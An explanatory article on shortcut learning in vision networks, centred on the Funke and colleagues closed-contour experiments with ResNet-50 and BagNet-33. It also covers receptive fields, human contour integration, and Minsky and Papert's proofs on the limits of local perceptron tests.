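# Shortcut learning in vision models: when a task meant to need the whole image is solved with local cues

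## Shortcuts, local cues and tasks meant to need the whole image

In machine learning, shortcut learning occurs when a model learns a rule that gives correct answers on its training data, and on new data of the same kind, but fails on other examples where the intended rule would still work. Many of the known cases come from computer vision. Some of the hardest to notice involve tasks that appear to require the whole image, such as deciding whether a line closes on itself, whether two shapes are the same, or where a tangled line ends. People do these tasks by following the line or comparing whole shapes, but a neural network may get the same answers from a small regularity in how the drawing program produces the images.

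Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, trained a network to decide whether a drawing made of straight black lines contained a closed outline. It was right on 99.95% of new drawings from the same program. When they changed the colour of the lines without training the network further, its accuracy dropped almost to chance (50%). People, by contrast, picked out the closed outline in 90.52% of trials with white lines.

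The first score of 99.95% showed only that the network had some rule that matched the labels on drawings from that one program. The rule could have been to follow the outline all the way round, but other rules would explain the score equally well. In an essay for The Gradient, Borowski and Funke wrote that they had expected from the start that the network would struggle, because convolutional networks mostly process small neighbourhoods of the image.

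### How much of the image a network can use

Each layer of a convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. A unit in the first layer (one number in that layer's output) therefore depends on a patch the size of the kernel, often 3 × 3 pixels. A unit in the second layer depends on a 3 × 3 block of first-layer units, and through them on a 5 × 5 patch of the image. The region of the image that can influence a unit is its receptive field. It widens with every layer, and faster when a layer moves its kernel more than one position at a time; the size of that step is the stride. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width for a simple stack of $L$ layers:

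$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the kernel width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. Three layers of width 3 give a receptive field of 7 pixels with stride 1 and 15 pixels with stride 2. ResNet-50, the 50-layer network in the closed-outline experiment, has several paths from input to output. The widest gives a field of 483 pixels, which is larger than the drawings, which were 256 pixels across.

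The formula shows that distant pixels can influence a unit, but not how strongly, because it counts every pixel with any influence at all. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a unit's output changes when each pixel changes slightly. They found the influence concentrated near the centre of the field, because central pixels have more paths to the output. For example, with a single row of pixels and ten layers of kernels two pixels wide, the field spans 11 pixels. The middle pixel reaches the output along 252 different paths, and each end pixel along only one. With more layers, the influence takes on a bell shape whose width grows as the square root of the number of layers, while the nominal field grows linearly.

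Their proof covers simplified networks, and training can enlarge the region of real influence. In a network for labelling street scenes, with a nominal field of 505 pixels, that region grew from about 100 pixels across before training to about 150 after. Most of the nominal field still had very little influence.

The vision transformer, a design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), has no such gradual widening. It cuts the image into square patches, so that an image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 16 × 16 becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds another list that encodes the patch's position. For every patch, an attention layer then computes a similarity score with each patch in the sequence, converts the scores into weights, and forms a weighted sum over the patches. Patches at opposite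 edges of the image can thus affect one another in the first layer, though whether they do depends on training. Attention runs in several parallel copies, called heads, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers drew on most of the image while others drew mainly on nearby patches.

Researchers seldom train either kind of network from scratch. They usually pretrain it on a large collection such as ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and then fine-tune it. To fine-tune a network, they replace its final layer, which produces the class scores, with one that has as many outputs as the new task needs, and continue training on a smaller set of images. Funke and colleagues gave their ResNet-50 a single output, for open or closed, and adjusted all its weights on 14,000 drawings. A simpler method leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains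 only a linear readout on top. In both cases, the network starts the new task with features it learned from photographs, and these affect which rules it can easily find.

A large receptive field lets a model use distant information but doesn't force it to. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained a small convolutional network and a small transformer on images that combined one of four shapes with one of four textures. The correct answer was the shape, but in training the texture nearly always predicted it. On test images that kept this match, the transformer scored 100%. On images where shape and texture pointed to different answers, it scored 3.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it chose the answer that matched the texture 93.7% of the time. The convolutional network scored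 5.6%, but it reached 81.2% when its training began with textures that carried no information about the shape. Its receptive field was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the training images.

### Rules that pass one test and fail another

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules into sets that sit one inside another. The outermost set holds every possible rule, and most of these are useless. Within it lie the rules that fit the training images. Some of them depend on quirks of those particular images and fail on new ones, which is the familiar problem of overfitting. The rest also pass a same-distribution test, that is, a test on new images from the same process that made the training images. (The usual technical name is an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed".)

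A smaller set of rules also passes altered-image tests, which give the network, without retraining, images that differ systematically from the training images but keep their correct answers. Geirhos and colleagues use the broader term "out-of-distribution test". The smaller set includes the intended strategy, the way of solving the task that its designers had in mind. A shortcut passes the same-distribution test but fails on altered images that the intended strategy would handle.

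Their toy example uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A network using any of these rules would also pass a test of any size drawn from the same distribution. A small network in which every unit had access to every pixel learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the answer. Varying the size of the objects would similarly expose a network that counted white pixels.

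The expectation that a network should base its answer on shape comes from people, since nothing in the training images marks shape as the right basis. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". For the same reason, membership of the innermost set is always provisional and depends on which alterations people have thought to try. The closed-outline network coped with curved outlines and with outlines that had more edges than any in its training set, so an experimenter who stopped there would have had decent grounds for thinking it had learned what closure is.

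The stars and moons also show that a shortcut need not be local, since counting white pixels uses the entire image. A local cue, such as texture, is a feature visible within a small patch of the image that carries information about the label. Relying on one is not always a mistake, because some tasks do depend on a small detail. It is a problem when the designers believe they have set a global task, one whose answer cannot be guessed better than chance from a few small patches. A set of drawings fails this standard even if a short loose end indicates an open outline only slightly more often than not.

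A network can settle on such a rule even when a better one exists, because training for classification rewards any feature that separates the classes. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy, the most common measure of error in training, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They cite a system for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans that did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the picture, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. More data rarely removes such shortcuts. It cannot be expected to remove them from computer-generated drawings, because a program that leaves a telltale mark in one drawing will leave the same mark in new ones.

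### How people join up a contour

Many of these tasks are meant to be solved the way human vision would solve them, by contour integration, which joins separate line elements across the image into one continuous line or outline. This is necessary because neurons at the early stages of vision have small receptive fields, so different cells respond to different parts of a long edge. The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century, who studied how people group parts into wholes, proposed a principle of good continuation, by which elements that lie along a smooth path appear to belong together. *Top-Down Control in Contour Grouping* (2013) describes the standard experiment, in which viewers see a field of small striped patches at random angles. In some displays a few of the patches line up along an invisible smooth path, and viewers have to report whether such a path is there. Viewers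 cannot tell from any single patch and do not know the path's shape in advance, so they have to group the patches correctly. People manage this even when the alignment is imperfect or something hides part of the contour. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity to alignment in object recognition. They reduced the outlines of everyday objects to scattered fragments and asked 50 people to name the objects. Those who saw short line segments pointing along the outline did better than those who saw plain dots, by about two standard deviations.

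### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A network that does well on a task people solve by contour integration may not be integrating contours itself. We need to answer three separate questions before concluding from its score that it is.

Whether a task has a local solution depends on its images and labels, not on any particular network, so one model that solves the task with local cues is enough to show that such a solution exists. Funke and colleagues trained BagNet-33, a convolutional network that averages the evidence from patches only 33 pixels wide, on their closed-outline drawings, and it reached nearly 90% accuracy. The task therefore did not require the whole image, although its designers had hoped it would. A failure would have been weaker evidence, because another method might have found a local cue that BagNet-33 missed.

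A local cue can exist without a given network relying on it. ResNet-50 and BagNet-33 made errors on different sets of altered drawings, which suggests that ResNet-50 was not relying heavily on the cue that BagNet-33 used. The drop after the colour change shows that the rule depended on how the lines looked, but it does not show that the rule was local. A network that traced each whole outline, but could only trace dark ones, would have failed in the same way.

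A network might use the whole image, get every answer right, and still solve the task quite differently from people. For example, a simple program could start on a dark pixel and follow connected dark pixels until it returns to its starting point or reaches a dead end. On a clean drawing of a single line, this program correctly decides whether the line is closed, and it does not rely on local cues. But it doesn't use good continuation, and it would stop at the first gap in a dashed outline, which people easily see as closed.

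Evidence on this last question has to come from the pattern of successes and failures across many conditions, which Lonnqvist and colleagues collected by testing more than 1,000 networks on their fragmented objects. Most of the networks tested without any fitting to the task scored near chance (8.33%), but GPT-4o, a since-replaced OpenAI model that takes images and text, came close to human accuracy. When the researchers fitted a linear readout to each network, accuracy correlated strongly (0.81) with the amount of data used in the network's original training and depended much less on its architecture.

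The networks also did better with line segments than with dots, as people do. Lonnqvist and colleagues take this as a sign that networks and people solve the task in partly similar ways. It is better evidence than matching accuracy would be, but a segment, unlike a dot, shows the outline's direction at that point, so a network could benefit from individual segments without joining any of them together.

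## A worked case: telling closed contours from open ones

Before the study in which ResNet-50 scored 99.95% on closed outlines, the same research group compared people with VGG-19, an older convolutional network pretrained to recognise objects. In *Comparing the ability of humans and DNNs to recognise closed contours*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2018) trained a readout on VGG-19's features to tell closed outlines from open ones. With dark lines on a plain background, people were right 92% of the time and the model 91%. With photographs behind the drawings, people fell to 71% and the model to 64%. The gap widened when the lines were light. People then scored 96% on a plain background and 82% on photographs, but the model scored only 88% and 64%, so the similar scores with dark lines had been a poor guide to how similar the two were.

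In the later study, Funke and colleagues fine-tuned all of ResNet-50 on the task and then tried to work out which rule it had learned.

### The drawings

Each image was 256 pixels square, with black lines on a uniform grey background. One of the lines, the main contour, had three to nine straight segments and was either closed or open. To draw a closed contour, the program picked three to nine points around a centre, each at a random angle and distance, and joined them. To draw an open one, it put two points at one of the angles, 20 to 50 pixels apart, and made them the ends of the line, which left a gap. To keep contours from nearly touching themselves by accident, the program threw out any shape in which a corner came within 10 pixels of a segment elsewhere on the contour.

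If the image contained only the contour, a single loose end would show that it was open. To make the task harder, the program therefore added 10 to 25 extra lines, called flankers. According to Funke and colleagues' appendix, each flanker had either one segment or two segments of equal length that met at an angle of at least 45°, and each segment was 32 to 64 pixels long. The program placed the flankers one at a time, at least 10 pixels from the other lines, and cut off any part that extended past the border.

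Every drawing also had a twin with the same flankers and almost the same main contour, closed in one and open in the other. Training used one drawing from each pair, while testing used both. Testing on both twins rules out shortcuts based only on the flankers, because they give both twins the same answer and so score exactly 50%. The pairing also keeps the total amount of black very similar in the two classes.

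However, the twins did not remove differences between the flankers and the main contour. Flanker segments were always at least 32 pixels long, while segments of the main contour could be shorter.

### How people and ResNet-50 scored

An accuracy of 99.95% means about three mistakes in a test set of 5,600 drawings. To see how people would do, Funke and colleagues recruited 19 observers who did not know the purpose of the experiment. In each trial, a closed and an open drawing (never twins) appeared one after the other for 100 milliseconds each, with a 300-millisecond blank screen in between. The observers kept their eyes on a spot in the centre and reported which drawing had the closed contour. They were right in 88.39% of trials.

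It would be a mistake to read these two scores as a contest that the network won. The observers had a tenth of a second per image and would probably have done better with more. On the other hand, they chose between two drawings, one of which was certain to be closed, whereas the network had to judge each drawing on its own. Choosing between two is easier, and signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, gives a rough idea of how much easier. In this model, each drawing produces an impression of closedness that includes some random noise. The quantity $d'$ is the distance between the average impressions from closed and open drawings, measured in units of that noise. The expected accuracies are

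$$P_{\text{two drawings}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P_{\text{one drawing}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 88.39% with two drawings corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.69, and this gives about 80% with one. The conversion is only an illustration, since it assumes equal noise for both kinds of drawing and no preference for either answer. But it shows that the format alone can move a score by eight points.

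The observers scored 90.52% with white lines, no worse than with black lines, and the small difference is within the margin of error (the standard errors were 1.58 and 2.96 percentage points). But they did 48 practice trials when they first met a new line colour and received feedback after every trial, whereas the network had no training on white lines. People would surely cope with white lines without practice too, though this experiment didn't measure that.

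### Fifteen altered sets

Funke and colleagues then tested the network on 15 variants of the drawings, adjusting only the threshold that turns its output into an answer.

ResNet-50 gives each drawing a single score. Suppose open drawings score around +3 and closed ones around −3, so that a threshold of 0 separates them well. If thicker lines raised every score by 10, the network would label every drawing open and be right half the time, even though its scores still separated the two classes just as well. To avoid counting this as a failure to tell the classes apart, Funke and colleagues chose a new threshold for each altered set. They took the range that held 95% of the scores, tried 100 thresholds within it, and kept the one with the highest accuracy.

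Choosing a threshold this way uses the correct answers for the altered drawings, so the results slightly favor the network. This makes the failures more convincing, because if accuracy stays near 50% even with the best threshold, the network is giving open and closed drawings much the same scores.

| Change to the drawings | Number of sets | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Curvy contours, less than 100 pixels across | 2 | High |
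| An extra dashed, closed outline as a flanker | 1 | High |
| No flankers | 1 | High |
| More segments in the main contour than in training | 1 | High |
| Asymmetric flankers, with one long and one short segment | 1 | High |
| One to four open curvy contours as flankers | 1 | High |
| Larger curvy contours | 1 | Moderate drop |
| Binarised images | 1 | Reduced |
| Different line widths | 3 | Near chance |
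| Different line colours | 2 | Near chance |
| Dashed curvy contours | 1 | Near chance |

Five of the six sets near chance changed only how the lines looked. One of the colour sets had white lines. The other had a white line between two black ones, which also increased the total width from about 2.5 pixels to 4.5. A person would find these contours no harder to follow than the originals. But every line in the training set had the same colour and width, so a rule that depended on both was not penalised during training.

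The result for binarised images supports the same conclusion. The program drew each image at about four times its final size and then shrank it, which left a fringe of grey pixels along the edge of every line. Binarising an image sets each pixel to one of two values, which removes the fringe. Accuracy fell even though the contours stayed in place and remained open or closed as before.

The curvy contours come from a different formula. The program started with a circle of radius $r_c$ and made the radius wobble as it went round:

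$$r(\phi) = A_1 \sin\big(f_1(\phi + \theta_1)\big) + A_2 \sin\big(f_2(\phi + \theta_2)\big) + r_c$$

Here $\phi$ is the direction from the centre. The whole numbers $f_1$ and $f_2$, from 1 to 6, set how many bumps the outline has, $A_1$ and $A_2$ set their size, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ rotate them. To open the contour, the program removed one sixth of a full turn. On a plain circle 50 to 100 pixels across, this leaves a gap of 25 to 50 pixels, close to the range used in training. On a larger circle the gap is wider than any in the training set. So the test can't show whether the moderate drop for larger contours comes from their size or their gaps.

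For the dashed contours, the program removed 20 evenly spaced pieces that together made up half the line. People readily see such an outline as closed. ResNet-50 was near chance when the main contour was dashed, but it did well when the dashed outline was a flanker. Both results make sense if a dashed outline gave the network little evidence for or against closure. The success with the dashed flanker is therefore not clearly human-like, because someone who counts dashed outlines as closed would find a closed outline in every drawing of that set.

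Some of the other successes are also weaker evidence than they look. The two sets of smaller curvy contours, like the no-flanker set, contained no flankers, according to the appendix of Funke and colleagues. In all three, a network could score well by checking for a loose end anywhere in the image, without joining up the contour. These results do show that the network's rule did not depend on straight segments or flankers.

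Funke and colleagues also made the training harder to try to get a more robust rule. They placed photographs behind the lines at random levels of contrast, so that the network had to learn to separate the lines from clutter, and then repeated the altered-image tests at six contrast levels. Performance changed on some of the sets, but they do not report that it improved on all of them. The lines in the training drawings kept the same width even though the backgrounds varied.

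### A network limited to small patches

Results on the altered sets suggested that ResNet-50 was not solving the task as people do, but they didn't show how else it could be solved. To look for another way, Funke and colleagues trained a BagNet, a network whose design prevents it from following a contour across the image. Brendel and Bethge introduced BagNet in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), and built it so that they could trace how each part of a photograph contributed to a decision.

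BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 × 3 kernels replaced by 1 × 1 kernels. Each layer widens the receptive field by an amount proportional to $k_l - 1$, where $k_l$ is the kernel width, so a 1 × 1 layer adds nothing. BagNet-33 keeps enough 3 × 3 kernels to give its last convolutional layer a receptive field of 33 × 33 pixels. In the closed-outline drawings, this field spans about an eighth of the image's width.

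The network turns each patch $x_i$ into a list of 2,048 features, $f(x_i)$. A linear classifier then converts the list into one number, the evidence from that patch, and the network averages the evidence over all $N$ patches:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w \cdot f(x_i) + b\big)$$

Every patch uses the same weights $w$ and constant $b$. In the closed-outline task, positive evidence counts towards "open" and negative evidence towards "closed".

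A BagNet's score for an image is the average of its patch scores, so a heatmap of those scores accounts for the decision exactly. An ordinary ResNet-50 doesn't allow this, because each unit near its output can depend on most of the image, and the effect of one region depends on what the others contain. In a BagNet, the effects of changing two regions always add up if the regions are far enough apart. In Brendel and Bethge's example, a picture of five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

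For the same reason, BagNet-33 cannot represent that a loose end in one corner belongs to the same line as a segment in another. But it can add up evidence from all over the image, which lets it do something close to counting. This total is the only way its answers can depend on the whole image.

BagNet-33 scored close to 90%. Brendel and Bethge had suggested using their networks this way, to find a lower bound on how well local features of a given size can solve a task. The score is close to the 88.39% that people achieved on a briefer and differently arranged version. If the researchers had been looking for a model that matched people's accuracy, they could have picked BagNet-33, even though it cannot integrate contours.

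### Loose ends on short segments

In the heatmaps of BagNet-33's evidence, most patches had scores near zero, and open drawings had many more patches with positive scores than closed ones. According to Funke and colleagues, the network often detected an open contour by a loose end on a short segment. Flankers also had loose ends, but always on segments of at least 32 pixels, so a loose end on a shorter segment had to belong to the main contour and meant that it was open. If no such end appeared, this counted as evidence that the contour was closed.

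If the last segment of an open contour is short, a patch 33 pixels wide is just large enough to contain both the loose end and the corner where the next segment begins. At the end of a flanker, a patch of the same size will usually contain only a straight line that stops. A short final segment would also explain why the group's descriptions of the cue differ, since it would produce both of the features they mention. *The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception*, an earlier conference paper by Borowski, Funke and colleagues (2019), describes the cue as several edges close to the endpoints of an open contour. The essay for The Gradient mentions only the length of certain lines.

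Some simple arithmetic shows why the length of the segment matters so much, and why the flankers did part of their job. Suppose a rule ignores length and only counts loose ends. Each flanker has two, so a drawing with $K$ flankers has $2K$ loose ends if the main contour is closed and $2K + 2$ if it is open. With a fixed number of flankers, this count would give the right answer every time. But $K$ can take 16 values, from 10 to 25, all equally likely. A count of 20 can come only from a closed drawing and a count of 52 only from an open one, while every even number from 22 to 50 is equally likely for either. The rule is therefore certain about one drawing in 16 and has to guess on the rest:

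$$\frac{1}{16}\times 100\% + \frac{15}{16}\times 50\% \approx 53\%$$

(This ignores flankers cut off at the border, which lose some of their ends.) So varying the number of flankers made the plain count nearly useless, although 53% is still above chance.

Now take a cue that occurs in a share $p$ of open drawings and a share $q$ of closed ones. If a rule answers "open" whenever the cue is present and "closed" otherwise, and the two classes are equally common, its accuracy is

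$$\frac{p + (1 - q)}{2}$$

A cue that occurs in 80% of open drawings and no closed ones gives 90% accuracy, because the rule gets every closed drawing right and four fifths of the open ones. The 80% is only an illustration, and the real cue probably separated the two classes less cleanly. A 32-pixel flanker segment lying diagonally spans only about 23 pixels horizontally and vertically, so its end and its corner can fit into one patch. A flanker cut off by the border can also leave a short piece behind. But BagNet-33 doesn't have to make a yes-or-no decision about each patch, and can combine several weaker cues.

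A cue of this kind doesn't need to be present in every open drawing. A network could use segment length to get about nine answers in ten right even if some open contours had long final segments. A researcher who found those contours might conclude that segment length didn't give the answer away, which would be true of those drawings but not of the whole set.

### Which rule did ResNet-50 use?

The asymmetric flankers directly test the short-segment cue. In this altered set, each two-segment flanker had one long and one short segment instead of two of equal length, so loose ends on short segments now appeared in closed drawings too. BagNet-33 failed on this set, as expected if the heatmaps had been read correctly, but ResNet-50 did well. Funke and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50's strategy "did not heavily depend on the local feature" found with BagNet-33.

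This conclusion is well supported, but it concerns only one cue. ResNet-50 could still have used another local cue, several at once, or the whole contour. The figure caption makes the stronger claim that ResNet-50 does not use BagNet's local decision-making process. The experiment can't quite show this, because a network with several cues might use the short segments when they are informative and still do well without them.

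The two networks also differed in their training. ResNet-50 learned from a fixed set of 14,000 drawings, whereas Funke and colleagues gave BagNet-33 newly generated drawings in each of 100 passes and kept the weights from the best pass. Some of the differences between the networks on the altered sets could therefore come from their training rather than the size of their receptive fields.

ResNet-50 could also have used another local cue, the gap between the two loose ends of an open contour. In the original drawings, this gap is always 20 to 50 pixels wide, so a patch somewhat larger than 33 pixels would usually contain both ends. Changing the lengths of the flanker segments doesn't change the gap, so a rule based on it could still work with asymmetric flankers. Such a rule would also fit the network's success on smaller curvy contours, whose gaps are about as wide, and its drop in performance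 on larger ones.

However, this rule works poorly on the set that used open curvy contours as flankers. Each drawing had one to four flankers, made by the same process as the main contour, and each flanker had its own gap, so finding a gap doesn't show whether the main contour is closed. Counting the gaps helps only a little. If the four possible numbers of flankers are equally common, the count gives the answer for one drawing in four and the rest must be guessed, for an accuracy of 62.5%. ResNet-50's accuracy on this set remained high.

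Of the seven solved sets, this one is the best evidence that the network had learned something about closed contours, and not only about signs of open ones. But it doesn't show that the network traced the whole contour. For example, closed curvy contours also differ from open ones in how much line they contain, and a network could combine this with the number of loose ends to tell them apart.

The near-chance results for new widths and colours do little to show whether the network uses a local rule or follows contours, because either method could fail on unfamiliar lines. Training the network on lines of many widths and colours and then altering the contours could reveal more. If the network still failed on dashed outlines, for example, an unfamiliar colour could not explain the failure.

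The group's claims about ResNet-50 became more cautious over time. In 2019, Borowski and colleagues stated plainly that the model had not learned the concept of closed contours. Besides the altered sets, they cited adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to make a network give the wrong answer. Barely visible changes in brightness reversed ResNet-50's decision, although the contours looked the same to people. This shows that the network responds to something people ignore, but a network that integrates contours could also have this weakness.

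The main text of the published article no longer relies on these examples. In it, Funke and colleagues write that the failures suggest the model solves the task differently from humans, and add that it is "equally difficult to prove that the model does not understand the concept". This more cautious wording fits the evidence better, though they still write in one caption that the model did not learn what closedness is.

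Later work on what convolutional networks can do also justifies the caution. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) tested AlexNet, an early convolutional network with no feedback and no attention layers. They used the standard contour experiment. Each image had 256 striped patches, and in half of the images 12 of them lined up along a hidden path. Each of these images had a partner with patches in the same places but with the 12 turned to random angles, so the spacing of the patches did not reveal which image had the path.

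Doshi and colleagues trained a separate linear readout on each layer of the network to see how much that layer could contribute. With random weights, no layer exceeded 60% accuracy. After pretraining on ImageNet, the best layer reached 68%. After they fine-tuned the whole network to detect paths, the best layer reached 94.3%.

To check whether the fine-tuned network had found a shortcut, the researchers then mapped which pixels most influenced the answer "path present". The influence was concentrated along the hidden path for a late layer, which reached 91.5% accuracy, but showed little or no such concentration for an early layer, which reached only 59.6%. The network also responded more strongly to the 12 patches when they lined up than when they pointed in random directions.

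This makes it hard to argue that ResNet-50's architecture prevented it from integrating contours. It is less clear from the maps how AlexNet did it. They show that the aligned patches mattered, but a network that only added up pairs of well-aligned neighbours would produce similar maps without representing the path as a single line. The two tasks also differ in that Doshi and colleagues removed the obvious cues other than alignment, while the closed-outline drawings still contained a cue that was enough for about 90% accuracy. Training on those drawings could reward contour integration, but a network could get most answers right without it.

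## Working out whether a task needs the whole image

Funke and colleagues found the short loose ends in their closed-outline drawings only after training a BagNet and studying its heatmaps. A designer can find some local cues earlier by working out how much the sum of small local measurements could reveal about the label. Much of the mathematics for this comes from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who studied the perceptron, an early neural network, at MIT in the 1960s.

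### Adding up small tests

A perceptron runs many small tests on a black-and-white image, multiplies each result by a weight, and compares the total with a threshold. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, describe it with a formula equivalent to

$$\psi(X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i \alpha_i\,\varphi_i(X) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $X$ is the set of black pixels, each $\varphi_i$ is a test that gives 0 or 1, $\alpha_i$ is its weight and $\theta$ is the threshold. A test can be arbitrarily complicated, but it can depend on only a limited number of pixels. The order of a property is the smallest number $k$ for which tests of at most $k$ pixels each are enough to determine the property correctly for every image.

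For example, "more than 100 black pixels" has order 1, and "exactly 100 black pixels" has order 2. Convexity has an order of at most 3, although it seems to concern the shape as a whole. For every pair of pixels, a test checks whether both are black while the pixel midway between them is white. A figure is convex exactly when all of these tests give 0.

The three pixels in such a test can lie far apart. Minsky and Papert also studied perceptrons with a diameter limit, in which all the pixels of a test must lie within a small region. These perceptrons can still recognise some shapes. For a triangle, they only need to count corners and heavily penalise anything a triangle lacks, such as a loose line end. But they cannot recognise connectedness, which means whether all the black pixels form a single piece.

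The proof needs only four drawings. *Hiding Figures*, a 2026 essay about drawing such images with an AI model, gives a simple version. Each drawing has three long parallel lines, one above another. At the left end, a short bridge joins the middle line to either the top line (position A) or the bottom line (position B). A second bridge, at the right end, also takes one of these two positions. If the bridges are in different positions (AB or BA), the three lines form one piece. If they are in the same position (AA or BB), two of the lines form a ring and the third is separate.

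Suppose the lines are so long that no test can see both ends. The total $f$ for a drawing is then a contribution from the left end, plus one from the right end, plus a constant from the middle. It follows that

$$f(AA) + f(BB) = f(AB) + f(BA)$$

To get all four drawings right, the perceptron must give totals above the threshold for AB and BA but not for AA and BB. The totals for AB and BA would then add up to more than the totals for AA and BB, which is impossible because the two sums are equal.

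The same argument applies to BagNet-33, because it averages the evidence from separate patches and compares the result with a threshold. If the two ends are more than 33 pixels apart, it cannot classify all four drawings correctly, however it is trained.

It can get three of them right, though. For example, a rule could give one point for each bridge in position A and answer "one piece" if there is at least one point. This rule is right about AB, BA and BB, and wrong only about AA. If the four drawings are equally common, its accuracy is 75%, even though neither end alone gives any information about the answer. So even when small tests provably cannot solve a task perfectly, they may still do better than chance.

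### Why connectedness has no bounded order

Removing the diameter limit is not enough to let a perceptron recognize connectedness. Minsky and Papert proved that connectedness has no bounded order, which means that if each test can look at only a fixed number of pixels, wherever they lie, the perceptron will fail on large enough images.

Their proof uses figures made of stacked rows. The odd-numbered rows are all black, and each even-numbered row contains any number of black pixels, possibly none. Such a figure is in one piece exactly when every even-numbered row has at least one black pixel to link the rows above and below it.

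Suppose an image has three even rows of four pixels each, and each test looks at no more than two pixels. Moving the black pixels around within an even row, or swapping two even rows, never changes the right answer. So if a perceptron gets every figure right, averaging its weights over all these rearrangements gives another perceptron that does too. The averaged perceptron treats all pixels in the even rows alike, and its total depends on only three counts. The two figures below have the same three counts.

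| Black pixels in the three even rows | In one piece? | Black pixels | Pairs in the same row | Pairs in different rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | Yes | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 3, 3, 0 | No | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The averaged perceptron must give both figures the same answer, so no perceptron of order 2 can do the task.

For the general case, take $m$ even rows with $4m^2$ pixels each, and tests of at most $K$ pixels. Let $x_i$ be the number of black pixels in the $i$-th even row. After the averaging, the total is a polynomial $Q(x_1, \dots, x_m)$ of degree at most $K$, because the number of pairs, triples and so on in a row is a polynomial in $x_i$ (the number of pairs, for example, is $x_i(x_i-1)/2$). With the threshold moved to zero, $Q$ must be positive when every row has a black pixel, and must not be positive when any row is empty. Minsky and Papert then substitute

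$$x_i = \big(t - (2i-1)\big)^2$$

As $t$ runs through the integers from 0 to $2m$, exactly one row is empty when $t$ is odd, and no row is empty when $t$ is even. $Q$ therefore has to switch between positive and not positive $2m$ times, which takes a polynomial of degree at least $2m$ in $t$. The substitution at most doubles the degree of $Q$, to $2K$, so $K$ must be at least $m$, and figures with more rows need tests that look at more pixels.

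In a note added to the paper, Minsky and Papert put the growth at no less than the square root of the number of pixels in the image. Wang's *On Connectedness* (2000) stresses that the theorem is about this growth. At any one image size, a perceptron could have a separate test for every connected figure, though it would need impractically many. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a particular dataset whose images are all the same size.

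It also doesn't show that a network with many layers must fail. Minsky and Papert found that connectedness is easy to check one step at a time. Their procedure scans the image, traces the boundaries it finds, and stores only two positions at any moment. They concluded that the difficulty comes from replacing a sequence of steps with a single sum of simple tests.

### What local counts can reveal

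One property of this kind does yield to local counting. The Euler number of a figure is its number of separate pieces minus its number of holes, and it equals

$$E = \text{black pixels} - \text{adjacent pairs} + \text{full } 2\times 2 \text{ blocks}$$

where two black pixels are adjacent if they share an edge. To see why, build the figure up in stages. Each pixel starts as a separate piece and adds 1. Each link between neighbours either joins two pieces or closes a loop, and both subtract 1. The four links in a full 2 × 2 block make a loop with no hole inside, so the last term adds 1 to correct for it.

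A straight line of five pixels has four adjacent pairs and no full blocks, so $E = 5 - 4 = 1$, matching one piece and no holes. A ring of eight pixels around an empty centre has eight adjacent pairs and no full blocks, so $E = 8 - 8 = 0$, matching one piece and one hole. Filling in the centre removes the hole and gives $E = 9 - 12 + 4 = 1$.

These measurements all fit in a 2 × 2 pixel window, so if every image contains one curve and nothing else, local counting is enough to tell a closed curve from an open one. A network trained on such images would not need to follow the curve, even though the definition of a closed curve refers to all of it.

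The flankers in the closed-outline drawings largely prevented this. Each flanker is an open line, which adds 1 to the Euler number, and the number of flankers varied. For lines that don't branch or cross, the Euler number is half the number of loose ends, so using it works no better than counting the ends, which is barely better than guessing.

If none of the figures has a hole, a perceptron can test connectedness by counting. The Euler number then equals the number of pieces, so the perceptron only has to check that it is below 2. A dataset of solid blobs would have this weakness if the task were to say whether there is one blob or two. The four drawings with bridges do not have it, because each has an Euler number of 1. In AA and BB, the hole in the ring cancels out the second piece.

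A modern network can do more with local counts than compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Vilfan (1972), in *The Complexity of Finite Functions*, considered a machine that slides a small window over the image, counts how often each pattern appears in it, and then computes any function of the counts. Even this machine cannot tell whether a figure is connected. Vilfan drew a connected and a disconnected figure that have identical counts for 2 × 2 windows, and showed that enlarging both makes them match for larger windows too. The machine can compute the Euler number, but of the properties that survive bending and stretching, it can recognise only those that depend on the Euler number alone.

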